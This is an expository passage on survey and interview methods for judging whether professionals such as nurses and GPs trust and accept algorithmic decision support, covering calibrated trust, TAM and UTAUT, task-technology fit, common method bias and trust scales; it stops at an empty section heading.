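# Survey and interview methods for judging whether professionals trust and accept algorithmic decision support

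## What researchers ask professionals about decision tools

A decision support tool is software that gives a professional a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such tools to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employers to rank applicants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers see a risk score when they decide whether to pursue a referral about a child. *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a guide from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes that score as a prediction of whether the child will later enter foster care. Organisations that buy or build these tools usually use questionnaires or interviews to find out whether staff will trust them, use them and find them suited to the work.

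US law reflects the idea that the professional decides. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, Congress took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists the criteria. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and let that professional review the basis for them, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software. Because this test concerns what the makers intend, researchers have to study on the ward how nurses actually use the recommendations, including when they are tired.

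### A score on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital installs software that reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level from the electronic record and calculates a score from 0 to 10. A high score means the patient may soon deteriorate. When the score reaches 7, an alert appears on the nurse's screen with advice to call a doctor, and the nurse decides whether to call.

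For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed fifteen nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals about a system they use that converts vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. The larger hospital, with over 1,000 beds, had about 150,000 alerts in 2019. Its protocol specifies who must examine the patient and who must be told the score at each level, though any nurse or doctor may call the emergency team at any time.

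### Trust and calibrated trust

Many researchers in this field start from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations that involve uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions hold on a hospital ward. A nurse cannot know whether a patient will deteriorate overnight, and a wrong guess can harm the patient and lead to an inquiry into the nurse's conduct.

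Lee and See define trust as an attitude because earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and even the state of being exposed to risk. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse believes that a warning score has caught past emergencies, feels able to count on it, intends to call for help when it reaches 7, and then perhaps calls. Trust is the feeling of being able to count on the score. Reliance is the behaviour of following or using a tool's output, in this case the call, which a researcher observes rather than asks about. Workload, lack of time and the nurse's confidence in unaided judgement also affect whether the nurse calls, so a researcher who counts the call as trust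 will mistake their effects for trust.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (how well the tool does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). One nurse might trust the ward score because it picked up last week's infection, another because the arithmetic makes sense, and a third because she believes the hospital bought it to help patients and not to save on staff. Any of these grounds can fail without the others. The Brisbane nurses had been trained on their system but still complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores.

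Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which leads to disuse. (Some researchers treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions.) Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours without stepping in. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit these might have brought.

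Trust can also be calibrated more finely, and Lee and See call it specific when it changes with the tool's capability from one function or situation to another. On the invented ward, patients with chronic lung disease may always have low oxygen levels, so the score alarms too often for them, though it works well for everybody else. A nurse with specific trust discounts the alert for these patients but heeds it for others, and a single answer to "How much do you trust the score?" cannot show that difference.

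Professionals' answers alone cannot show whether their trust in a tool is calibrated, because calibration compares trust with how often the tool is right. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and reported that 26.8% tended to over-trust AI alerts, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted them. They formed these groups from the nurses' scores for alert fatigue, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it), mental workload, psychological safety, resilience and sleep. The groups may well differ in ways that matter, but the survey cannot show whether any group's trust was calibrated, because it did not compare the nurses' trust with a record of which alerts had been right.

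### Reliance with and without trust

Reliance on a tool is appropriate when people follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Suppose 200 patients pass through the invented ward in a month and 10 of them deteriorate. The score reaches 7 for 8 of those 10, and also for 22 patients who stay well. A nurse who calls whenever the score reaches 7, and never otherwise, relies on the score completely, but makes 22 needless calls and misses two patients. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. They point out that people who simply comply with a very accurate tool will get good results even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

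Raw accuracy is a poor guide here. The score classifies 176 of the 200 patients correctly, but a nurse who ignored it and never called anyone would be right about 190 and miss all ten who needed help.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A nurse may trust the ward score but ignore it because three other patients need attention or because opening the screen takes too long. Lee and See note that an operator may trust automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. In Nesta's interviews with public sector practitioners, one who travelled to schools in rural England often could not use the predictive tool because the connection was poor, while old computers and program glitches kept others from using it.

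A nurse may also distrust the score but follow it exactly because managers require the call to the doctor. A junior doctor in Brisbane described patients whose systolic blood pressure is normally 95 and who feel perfectly well. When it drops to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90, the nurse has to notify the doctor, even in the middle of the night. A usage log, the record a tool keeps of who used it and how, would show that call as reliance, but not that both the nurse and the doctor thought it unnecessary.

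Rules can also keep staff from acting. Several experienced nurses told Blythe and colleagues that they had seen staff suspect deterioration and do nothing because the score had not crossed the threshold. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2024) reports similar accounts from sixteen nurses at a London hospital that uses Britain's National Early Warning Score. They said that junior nurses relied too heavily on the score, while senior nurses managed deteriorating patients themselves. The juniors' behaviour might be overtrust, but it might equally be obedience, or fear of bothering a senior colleague over a patient whose score looks fine. Blythe and colleagues note that their participants did not raise the concern with trust found in an earlier study of clinicians, which makes some sense where a protocol prescribes the response.

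### Acceptance and fit

Acceptance is willingness to use a tool, and researchers usually measure it as stated intention or reported use. This tradition goes back to Davis's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (1985). Davis wrote about systems that office workers could choose whether to use, and worried that designers tested the objective performance of prototypes without finding out whether anybody would use them. He proposed showing people a prototype briefly and measuring their motivation to use it in their own jobs.

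Usage shows acceptance only when professionals can choose whether to use a tool, and hospital staff may not have that choice. If managers require every nurse to open the ward score at every round, usage doesn't show whether nurses would open it willingly. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002), a field study in banking, found that the relationships in the usual acceptance models differ when an employer mandates the technology. *IT-adoption and the interaction of task, technology and individuals* (Ammenwerth, Iller and Mahler, 2006) defines adoption by usage for voluntary systems and by how far users accept the system for mandatory ones. Researchers therefore depend most on self-report when use is mandatory.

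Fit is how well a tool matches the task, the workflow and the user's role. A nurse may trust the ward score and be willing to use it, but it may arrive an hour after the round at which the doctor could have acted on it. Ammenwerth and colleagues distinguish the fit between person and technology, between technology and task, and between person and task. The last is easily forgotten. If nurses see no point in documenting the nursing process, better documentation software will not persuade them to use it.

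One study examined a computer system for nursing documentation, rather than a decision support tool, that the University Hospitals of Heidelberg introduced between 1998 and 2001. On four wards, 56 nurses rated whether they wanted to keep working with it on a scale from 1 to 4. Three wards accepted the system quickly. On the fourth, acceptance was very low shortly after the introduction and still rather low months later. Because acceptance differed between wards using the same software, a hospital-wide average would not have described any of them accurately.

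Answers about trust and usefulness can differ within a single questionnaire. In *AI-powered nursing handoffs*, a survey on bringing AI into nurses' work, the most common answer about trust was that respondents trusted AI slightly, while the most common answer about usefulness was that they expected it to be moderately useful. A report that combined these answers as "attitudes to AI" would hide the difference.

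### What surveys and interviews yield

Self-report is any answer that people give about their own attitudes, behaviour or performance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviews thirty ways of measuring trust. It classes sixteen of them as self-report, a term it uses for questions with set responses. Interview answers are also self-report, because the researcher still relies on people's own accounts.

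In a survey, many people answer the same questions using the same response options, so researchers can count answers, compare wards and repeat the survey later. Researchers found the lagging Heidelberg ward this way. To explain why it lagged, Ammenwerth and colleagues drew on a wider set of evaluations, including group interviews and checks of nursing records.

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but collect more detail from each. Blythe and colleagues spent an average of 42 minutes with each participant. They first asked about the person's background and experience with warning scores, then had participants talk through their decisions about a deteriorating patient and name whatever got in the way. These interviews produced the reports of nurses who did not call for help when a score was below the threshold. A usage log would show neither an alert nor a call in those cases, and a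 survey would detect them only if its designer had thought to ask.

Ratings and comments from the same people can also suggest different conclusions. Most of the nurses in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* agreed with statements in favour of AI models that predict patients' symptoms. In their comments, many expected the models to take up more of their time, though most thought a model could be easy to use. One nurse called the extra time the sacrifice for catching something early. A favourable rating from that nurse would be sincere but would still mislead a manager who hoped the models would save time.

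*Measurement of Trust in Automation* observes that self-report is cheap and fits almost any setting with little disturbance, although questions interrupt the work if asked during it and depend on memory if asked afterwards. Organisations can also use self-report before deployment. Davis argued that a live trial needs a nearly finished product and perhaps several weeks for people to get used to it, and disrupts the organisation again if the system is then withdrawn. A short demonstration followed by a questionnaire gives information while the design can still change. People can also explain their reasons, which records seldom include.

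Researchers also rely on users' evaluations because better measures are hard to get. *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems* (1995) argues that objective measures of a system's success are extremely difficult to obtain, so researchers substitute users' evaluations, with surprisingly weak evidence that the substitute works. It attributes part of the problem to the term "user evaluation", which names a way of measuring without specifying what is measured. The paper proposes asking users how well a system fits their tasks, which they should be able to judge. A survey of 259 users in nine companies strongly supported the view that they can.

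### Whether staff like the tool, use it well, and gain by it

If 80% of a hospital's nurses rate a ward score as useful, the hospital knows whether they like it. Studies often do not separate this question from whether staff use the tool well and whether it helps. In 1985, Davis named attitudes, usage and performance impacts as the standard criteria of success, and openly left the link between use and performance "aside for the moment". Later studies have not always been as explicit about omitting this link.

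Nesta defines good use of a decision tool as combining its output with professional judgement. In its interviews, more than a third of practitioners ignored the tool and very few deferred to it, apparently because their training had strongly discouraged deference. Nesta's definition concerns how people reach a decision, whereas appropriate reliance depends on whether they were correct to follow or override the tool. A nurse may weigh the ward score conscientiously against how the patient looks and still override it when the score was right. Similarly, ignoring a tool is a fault only where the tool would have improved the decision. Nurses can describe how they weigh the score, but researchers need to know what happened to the patients to tell how often the nurses were right to override it.

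Even if every nurse on a ward responded perfectly to an early warning score, patients might fare no better, because the nurses would have noticed the same patients anyway or because the doctor came too late to do anything. Blythe and colleagues note that these scores often fail to improve patient outcomes once hospitals deploy them. One possible reason, they suggest, is that some prediction models are no better than clinical judgement. Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, hold that a technology must be used and must fit the task to improve performance, but they do not list liking it as a condition. Data from over 600 people in two companies moderately supported their model.

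Some researchers distinguish between whether professionals find a tool useful and whether it improves their work. The intensive care nurses in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* described AI decision support as potentially useful for alerts, reviewing information and documentation. But the study concludes that its findings do not establish that AI improves decisions or reduces missed care, and that finding out would require verifying which nurses had used AI and directly measuring workload, staffing and system performance.

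## Questionnaires on acceptance and fit

To measure acceptance, researchers break it into beliefs that people can report and write several statements, called items, about each belief. A nurse on the invented ward might rate how far she agrees that the score would improve her job performance. Items scored together to measure one thing form a scale. Many questionnaires on decision support tools borrow their items from two models of how people come to accept office software.

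### The technology acceptance model

In 1989, Davis wrote that most subjective measures of computer systems had not been validated and that their relationship to actual use was unknown. To address this, his paper *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* introduced two scales. One measures perceived usefulness, the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job performance. The other measures perceived ease of use, the degree to which they believe using the system would take no effort.

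Davis wrote items from these definitions, pretested them for content validity (how well they cover the definitions) and tried them on 152 users of four programs, ending with six items for each scale. For usefulness, people rate whether the system would let them work faster, perform better, be more productive, be more effective and do the job more easily, and whether they would find it useful. For ease of use, they rate things such as how easy it would be to learn to operate the system and to get it to do what they want.

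Researchers often report scale reliability as Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between answers, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Davis reported 0.98 for usefulness, which with six items implies an average correlation of 0.89. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree about as strongly with the others, so the six items work almost as a single question. A high alpha does not show that a scale is valid, because nurses would answer six near-synonyms for productivity consistently even if they judged the score mainly by whether it kept patients safe.

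According to *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023), people's beliefs about a system's usefulness and ease of use determine whether they intend to use it, and intention predicts acceptance. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, found that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in stated intentions after 14 weeks. Ease of use had a small effect that faded with time, and other people's expectations had none. However, the participants were business students using a word processor, and the expectations of a senior colleague, such as a ward sister, may matter more to professionals.

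### The unified theory

By 2003 researchers could choose among eight models of acceptance, which together had 32 constructs (the beliefs or attitudes that scales measure). Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested all eight on employees of four organisations, three times over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intentions to use the technology. Venkatesh and colleagues then merged the overlapping constructs into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four main constructs.

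| Construct | What the person believes | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help me do my job better | "I would find the system useful in my job" |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | "Learning to operate the system is easy for me" |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" |
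| Facilitating conditions | The organisation and its equipment support use | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" |

In UTAUT, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence shape the intention to use a system, and intention and facilitating conditions shape use. The theory explained 69% of the variance in intention in the original organisations and 70% in two new ones. Those figures depend on letting age, gender, experience and voluntariness change the strength of the links, and a hospital survey of sixty nurses is too small to estimate so many effects.

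Some of the links also change with time. In the four organisations, ease of use affected intentions right after training but not later. Social influence mattered only where employers made use mandatory, and it faded as people gained experience. A hospital that surveys nurses in the week after training may therefore conclude that it should simplify the screens, even though six months later the nurses' intentions would depend mostly on whether the score helps them.

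Venkatesh and colleagues started with far more items than UTAUT now contains and kept the four with the highest loadings for each construct. An item's loading is how strongly it is related to the construct it represents. They warned that this method favours uniform scales and can narrow what a scale covers. One of the performance items they kept concerns the person's chances of getting a raise, which makes little sense for a nurse on a fixed pay scale. They dropped three items on compatibility, including "Using the system fits into my work style", which had loadings of about 0.7. The four items they kept for facilitating conditions cover resources, knowledge, technical compatibility with other systems and help with difficulties. An organisation that uses the standard UTAUT items therefore learns very little about fit.

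### Measuring fit

Scale names can be misleading here. The "job-fit" scale, one of the older scales that UTAUT drew on, also measures usefulness. Its items concern whether the system saves time and raises the quality or quantity of a person's output.

Goodhue and Thompson divided task-technology fit into parts in their 1995 study. Users rated the quality of the data, how easily they could find it, whether they had permission to see it, and whether data from different sources matched. Other items covered the timing of scheduled computer work, breakdowns, ease of use and training, and relations with the computer department. A manager can see from a low rating on one of these what to repair. For the ward score, comparable items would have nurses rate whether the score arrives before the doctor's round and whether it suits patients with chronic lung disease. But the original items concern corporate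 databases, so a researcher who rewrites them for a hospital cannot rely on the earlier evidence that they work.

Weiner and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2017, with three general scales for people who introduce new practices in health care. Each has four items with a blank for the name of the practice:

- **Acceptability**: whether the person approves of it, likes it, welcomes it and finds it appealing.
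- **Appropriateness**: whether it seems fitting, suitable, applicable and a good match.
- **Feasibility**: whether it seems implementable, possible, doable and easy to use.

Mental health counsellors read descriptions of a treatment that varied in qualities such as acceptability and appropriateness, and their scores changed with the descriptions. The final scales had alphas between 0.85 and 0.91. Acceptability is close to what this field calls acceptance, and appropriateness is close to what it calls fit.

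Twelve short items suit busy staff and allow comparisons between very different tools, but a low score for "a good match" does not show what fails to match. A nurse could rate the ward score low because of a problem with any of the three kinds of fit that Ammenwerth and colleagues distinguish. A sensible questionnaire would probably use the short scales to detect a problem and a few items written for the tool to locate it.

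### A survey of Dutch general practices

Herter, Khuc and colleagues (2026), in *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, applied UTAUT to a tool that helps general practices choose a treatment for urinary tract infections. A doctor or assistant enters the patient's characteristics, and the software draws a bar chart of the expected outcome of each treatment among similar patients, based on a database of 122,203 infections. It also shows the relevant part of the national guideline. Clicking on a treatment shows the number and ages of the patients used for the estimate.

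The study recruited 36 practices for four months in 2018. Most joined through care groups, regional organisations that required all their practices to take part, though nobody had to use the software. Afterwards Herter and colleagues invited all 263 users (116 doctors and 147 assistants) to fill in an online questionnaire, and about a quarter did so (36 doctors and 31 assistants). Each answer carried the respondent's software username.

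The questionnaire had 41 questions. In 28 of them, people rated a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) or marked it as not applicable. Twenty of these covered ease of use, usefulness, facilitating conditions and trust, which is not one of UTAUT's four main constructs. Four covered the quality of the system and satisfaction with it, and four covered attitudes to evidence, to the guideline and to research with observational data. In four open questions, people could explain how the software fitted their work, why they used it and what they would change. The rest covered personal and professional details, including earlier use of decision support.

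Before the questionnaire was used, four general practitioners who knew this kind of software but were not in the study reviewed the draft. Two of the researchers then coded the features of each question for the Survey Quality Predictor, an online tool that estimates a question's quality from a database of earlier questions, and revised the questions accordingly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted reliability coefficients ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 and the validity coefficients from 0.94 to 0.97.

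Those figures are predicted from the form of a question, not from Dutch doctors' answers. They can reveal a badly worded statement, but they cannot show that agreeing with "I trusted the outputs provided by the system" means trusting it in Lee and See's sense. Herter and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully validated the questionnaire.

| Statement, shortened | People who agreed |
|---|---|
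| I could understand how the algorithm made its predictions | 45 of 62 (73%) |
| I trusted the outputs | 42 of 62 (68%) |
| The output is useful in addition to the guideline | 40 of 62 (65%) |
| The tool supported my decisions | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| It was easy to fit the tool into my workflow | 31 of 65 (48%) |
| I used it while interacting with patients | 8 of 59 (14%) |
| It was easy to extract the relevant information | 47 of 60 (78%) |
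| It was easy to enter the patient's characteristics | 42 of 59 (71%) |
| Overall, I am satisfied | 39 of 61 (64%) |
| I would use it in future if it covered the most common diagnoses | 27 of 59 (46%) |

Most users could read the software easily, but fewer than half could easily fit it into their workday. The open answers help explain why, as many people found that the software took too much extra work and time. In many practices, assistants entered the patients and doctors used the results, which shifted work between them and led to extra discussion. The most common suggestion was to build the software into the electronic patient record. Averaging all the statements about ease would have hidden the difference between reading the software and fitting it into the workday.

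Some statements also measure something other than their label. The researchers classed "I used the system while interacting with my patients" as effort expectancy, though it describes behaviour. A doctor whose assistant had already entered the patient might well disagree with it even if the software was easy to use. For the item on intention, respondents had to imagine a version that covers the most common diagnoses. The 46% who agreed were therefore accepting software that did not yet exist, and the figure cannot show how many wanted to keep the tool they had.

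The questionnaire also covered benefit, and 40 of 61 people were unsure whether the tool had improved patient outcomes. Determining that would require patient records. Herter and colleagues report no significant differences between doctors and assistants, although their methods section describes no significance tests. With 36 people in one group and 31 in the other, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

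### High usefulness and weak intention

More of the Dutch respondents found the tool useful than intended to use a broader version of it. Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko (2026), in *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice*, found a similar gap in a review of 65 studies with 24,994 general practitioners in 14 European countries. They classed each study's findings on usefulness, ease of use, intention to use and actual use as positive, partial, negative or unclear. Usefulness was positive in 56 studies, while intention was positive in 3, partial in 55 and negative in 7. No study was clearly positive about ease of use, yet 63 reported actual use. Fuger and colleagues conclude that general practitioners use digital tools because they must.

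That is plausible, but the review counts studies rather than doctors, so a survey of 9,196 people weighs as much as a handful of interviews. Only seven of the studies concern AI or decision support, while the rest deal with telemedicine, electronic records and other digital tools. Six of those seven were positive about usefulness and six were partial on intention, which matches the larger pattern. The category of actual use is coarse, since all seven count as positive even though in one of them only 20% of about 1,000 British general practitioners reported using generative AI.

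The counts do not refute the technology acceptance model either. The model predicts that doctors who find a tool more useful than their colleagues do will have a stronger intention to use it. This can be true even when nearly all doctors find the tool useful and hardly any are keen to use it.

Researchers can also ask people directly why they do not use a tool. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys that asked people involved in hiring whether they combine applicants' scores by formula. One formula in the questionnaire gives a test 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and the CV 20%, so an applicant with 80, 60 and 70 points would score 72. Earlier research has found that such formulas predict better than an overall impression. Even so, 87% of the 93 mostly German respondents in the first survey most often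 relied on their own or their team's judgement, as did 82% of the 230 mostly American respondents in the second, which was run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Respondents who did not always use a formula chose their reasons from a list, and several of these reasons match UTAUT constructs. In the German survey, 30% said that no rules were available (facilitating conditions), 24% that colleagues or supervisors would not accept one (social influence) and 20% that a rule would not give better decisions (performance expectancy). The most common reason, at 35%, was that they used qualitative information they could not or did not want to quantify, which is a problem of fit.

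In the second survey, the most common reason against using a rule was that others would not accept it (28%). Also, 23% thought it their professional duty to use their own judgement, and 23% felt that a rule lowered their status or restricted their autonomy. The standard UTAUT items cover none of these reasons. Among people who used formulas at least sometimes, the most common main reason was higher predictive validity (45%), followed by ease of use (37%).

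Neumann and colleagues also tested whether respondents understood what they were rating, by explaining the difference between judgement and formula and then asking them to classify three invented hiring decisions. In the German survey 43% classified all three correctly, compared with only 7% in the second survey, although 90% of the graduates there said their studies had covered the subject. Neumann and colleagues doubted the quality of the second survey's answers and relied mainly on the German survey and on focus groups with psychologists. The Dutch survey contained no such test, so the 73% who agreed they could understand the algorithm's predictions may include people who would have failed it.

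### Common method bias

Acceptance models rely heavily on correlations between answers that the same people give on the same questionnaire. Some of the correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires. For example, one nurse may agree with most statements, another may avoid the ends of the scale, and a third may want to seem open to new technology. Each tendency affects a person's answers about both usefulness and intention. Researchers call the resulting distortion common method bias.

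Suppose that a nurse's answer about usefulness combines her real belief, with a loading of 0.7, her answering style, with a loading of 0.4, and random error. Her answer about intention has the same make-up. If the style is unrelated to her real views, the observed correlation between the two answers is

0.7 × 0.7 × (real correlation) + 0.4 × 0.4.

The shared response style adds 0.16 to the correlation between usefulness and intention, so the questionnaire would show a correlation of 0.16 even if the two were unrelated. With 215 respondents, the number in Venkatesh and colleagues' first test of UTAUT, that correlation would be statistically significant.

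Longer scales do not help, because averaging four such items for each belief cancels much of the random error but none of the shared response style, whose contribution rises from 0.16 to about 0.22. Negatively worded items can offset a habit of agreeing, because a person with that habit will agree both that the tool is easy and that it is too complex. But such items often fit their scales poorly, and Venkatesh and colleagues dropped the reverse-scored items on one attitude scale for that reason. Of the statements that Herter and colleagues list, only one, that the interface is too complex, is negative about the software.

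Defenders of single questionnaires reply that random error lowers the measured correlation. In the example, it cuts a real correlation of 0.6 to about 0.29, and response style adds 0.16, so the questionnaire shows 0.45. The questionnaire overstates the relationship only when the real correlation is below about 0.31.

The psychologist Paul Spector also argued in 2006 that if using one questionnaire inflated every correlation, everything in it should correlate with everything else, which is often not the case. The UTAUT data partly support him. Effort expectancy and social influence correlated at −0.16, −0.19 and −0.15 in the three rounds, while performance expectancy and intention correlated at 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. Even if a shared response style had added 0.16 to each of these last three correlations, between 0.22 and 0.28 would remain.

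Estimates of the size of common method bias vary. Cote and Buckley pooled 70 studies in 1987 and attributed about 26% of the variance in an average measure to the method, which would add 0.26 to the correlation between two measures that shared all of it. For research on information systems, Malhotra, Kim and Patil reanalysed 216 published correlations in 2006 and put the inflation at about 0.10 or less. Most of the significant results remained significant after correction. In 2009, however, Sharma, Yetton and Crawford found that, in studies of the technology acceptance model, the correlation between usefulness and use was higher where the measures were more open to this bias.

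For the Dutch survey, the Survey Quality Predictor's method effects, which range from 0.23 to 0.33 per statement, allow a rough estimate of how much a shared method adds to the correlation between two statements. The amount added is the product of the two statements' method effects and reliability coefficients. With typical values of 0.28 and 0.83, this is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.05. Random error would reduce a real correlation of 0.5 to 0.32, so the survey would show about 0.37. The estimate leaves out personal motives, such as the wish to please the researchers, because the tool's predictions are based only on the questions.

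On these figures, common method bias could produce a weak correlation by itself but not one of 0.4. It therefore misleads researchers most when they rank several weak influences on intention or treat a correlation of 0.15 as a finding. The bias also affects studies of fit. Goodhue and Thompson measured performance by asking users how much the systems helped them, so the same people rated both the fit and its supposed effect.

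Researchers can avoid part of the problem by taking one of the two measures from another source. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, for example, measured people's actual use of an email system instead of relying on their own reports. Intention and use are then measured by different methods, but usefulness and intention still share one, because researchers can learn about both only by asking. They can ask the two sets of questions some weeks apart, but they will lose some respondents in between.

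## Questionnaires on trust

Trust is not one of UTAUT's four main constructs, so researchers who want to measure it need other questions. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) sets out the scale that later researchers have cited most often. Jian and colleagues developed the scale's twelve statements for the US Air Force and published them in a journal in 2000.

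### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jian and colleagues built their trust questionnaire from vocabulary, whereas earlier researchers had started from theories of what trust consists of. They collected words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which words related to trust. They then added words from the students' own descriptions and dropped unrelated or ambiguous ones, which left 96 words.

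Next, 120 students rated how closely each word is related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in general, others trust between people or trust in automated systems. Jian and colleagues kept 30 words with strong ratings, and another 30 people rated how similar the words in each of the 435 possible pairs are. The researchers then sorted the words with cluster analysis, which groups things by their similarity, and turned each group for automated systems into one statement. "Sneaky" and "steal" became the statement about underhanded behaviour, and "reliability" was grouped with "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

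| Distrust | Trust |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in the system |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | The system provides security |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action or outputs | The system has integrity |
| I am wary of the system | The system is dependable |
| The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | The system is reliable |
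| | I am familiar with the system |
| | I can trust the system |

Respondents answer each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

None of the participants in these three steps rated a system they had used, and Jian and colleagues asked others to validate the scale on real systems. Some of the statements don't fit decision support tools well. A ward score takes no action, so a nurse responding to the statement about harmful outcomes has to guess whether the harm would come from the score, the alert or the call to the doctor, and "provides security" may make her think of passwords. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, doubt that people can meaningfully answer whether a source of AI health advice is underhanded. They also object that most trust scales have questions about properties of the system,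 such as its accuracy, and so measure how trustworthy it seems rather than the user's attitude.

### One score or two

Researchers score the twelve answers in two ways. In the first, they reverse each distrust answer by subtracting it from 8 and then average all twelve, which gives a single trust score. In the second, they average the seven trust answers and the five distrust answers separately.

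Suppose two nurses on the invented ward fill in the questionnaire. The first counts on the score for most patients but has seen it go wrong with lung patients, and her averages are 5.0 for trust and 4.6 for distrust. The second started last week and has no strong views, and her averages are 4.0 and 3.2. Their single scores are

(7 × 5.0 + 5 × (8 − 4.6)) / 12 = (35 + 17) / 12 = 4.33

(7 × 4.0 + 5 × (8 − 3.2)) / 12 = (28 + 24) / 12 = 4.33.

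A manager who sees only 4.33 would treat them alike, although the first nurse could explain what is wrong with the tool and the second needs time to get to know it. Lower scores have the same problem. A nurse who has never seen the tool may honestly answer 1 to everything, because she is neither confident in it nor suspicious of it at all. Her single score is 3.5, the same as that of an experienced colleague with a trust average of 3.5 and a distrust average of 4.5. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) object in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a single score cannot separate distrust from lack of knowledge.

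Jian and colleagues preferred the single score because their participants' ratings of the words for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 for automated systems. They concluded that the two are opposites and don't need separate measures. But they calculated that correlation across words, using each word's average rating from a group of students. It therefore shows that words close to trust in meaning are far from distrust, but leaves open whether a person can both trust and distrust a particular tool.

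### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers can calculate Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of scale reliability, from the variances of the answers as well as from their correlations. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

The variance of an item measures how much people's answers to it differ. If three items each have a variance of 2, the item variances add up to 6. When the answers are unrelated, high answers on one item offset low answers on another, so the total score also has a variance of 6 and alpha is 0. When everyone who answers high on one item answers equally high on the others, the differences add up, so the total score has a variance of 18 and alpha is 1. With a total-score variance of 15, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/15) = 0.9. Researchers often treat values above 0.8 as good.

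Alpha cannot show that a scale measures one thing. Scharowski and colleagues reported alphas of 0.94 for the seven trust items and 0.88 for the five distrust items, which imply average correlations of about 0.69 and 0.59 between the items in each group. Even if answers about trust had been unrelated to answers about distrust, the twelve items combined would still have had an alpha of about 0.84. A researcher who computed only that figure would call the scale good and miss that it combined two unrelated scores.

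A high alpha does not show that a high score is desirable, either. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item scale with an alpha of 0.944, on which a higher total means more trust. One item is "I would rely on AI without hesitation". A nurse with calibrated trust should disagree with that, at least for a tool that is sometimes wrong, which would lower her score. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, points out that trust scores in general do not measure competence. If nurses trust a tool more after training, their hospital therefore cannot conclude from this that they use it better.

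### Factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a scale measures. It treats the answers as the result of a few unseen causes, called factors, and infers these from the correlations between items. If one attitude lies behind all twelve answers, the correlation between any two items depends only on how strongly each is related to that attitude. If the trust items correlate with each other more than one attitude can explain, and the distrust items do too, researchers need a second factor.

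In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets the data suggest the number of factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and checks how closely the resulting model reproduces the correlations. Three common measures of the fit are:

- **SRMR**: the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts.
- **CFI**: how much better the model does than one in which no items are related.
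- **RMSEA**: the remaining misfit, with an allowance for how simple the model is.

### The test on 1,485 volunteers

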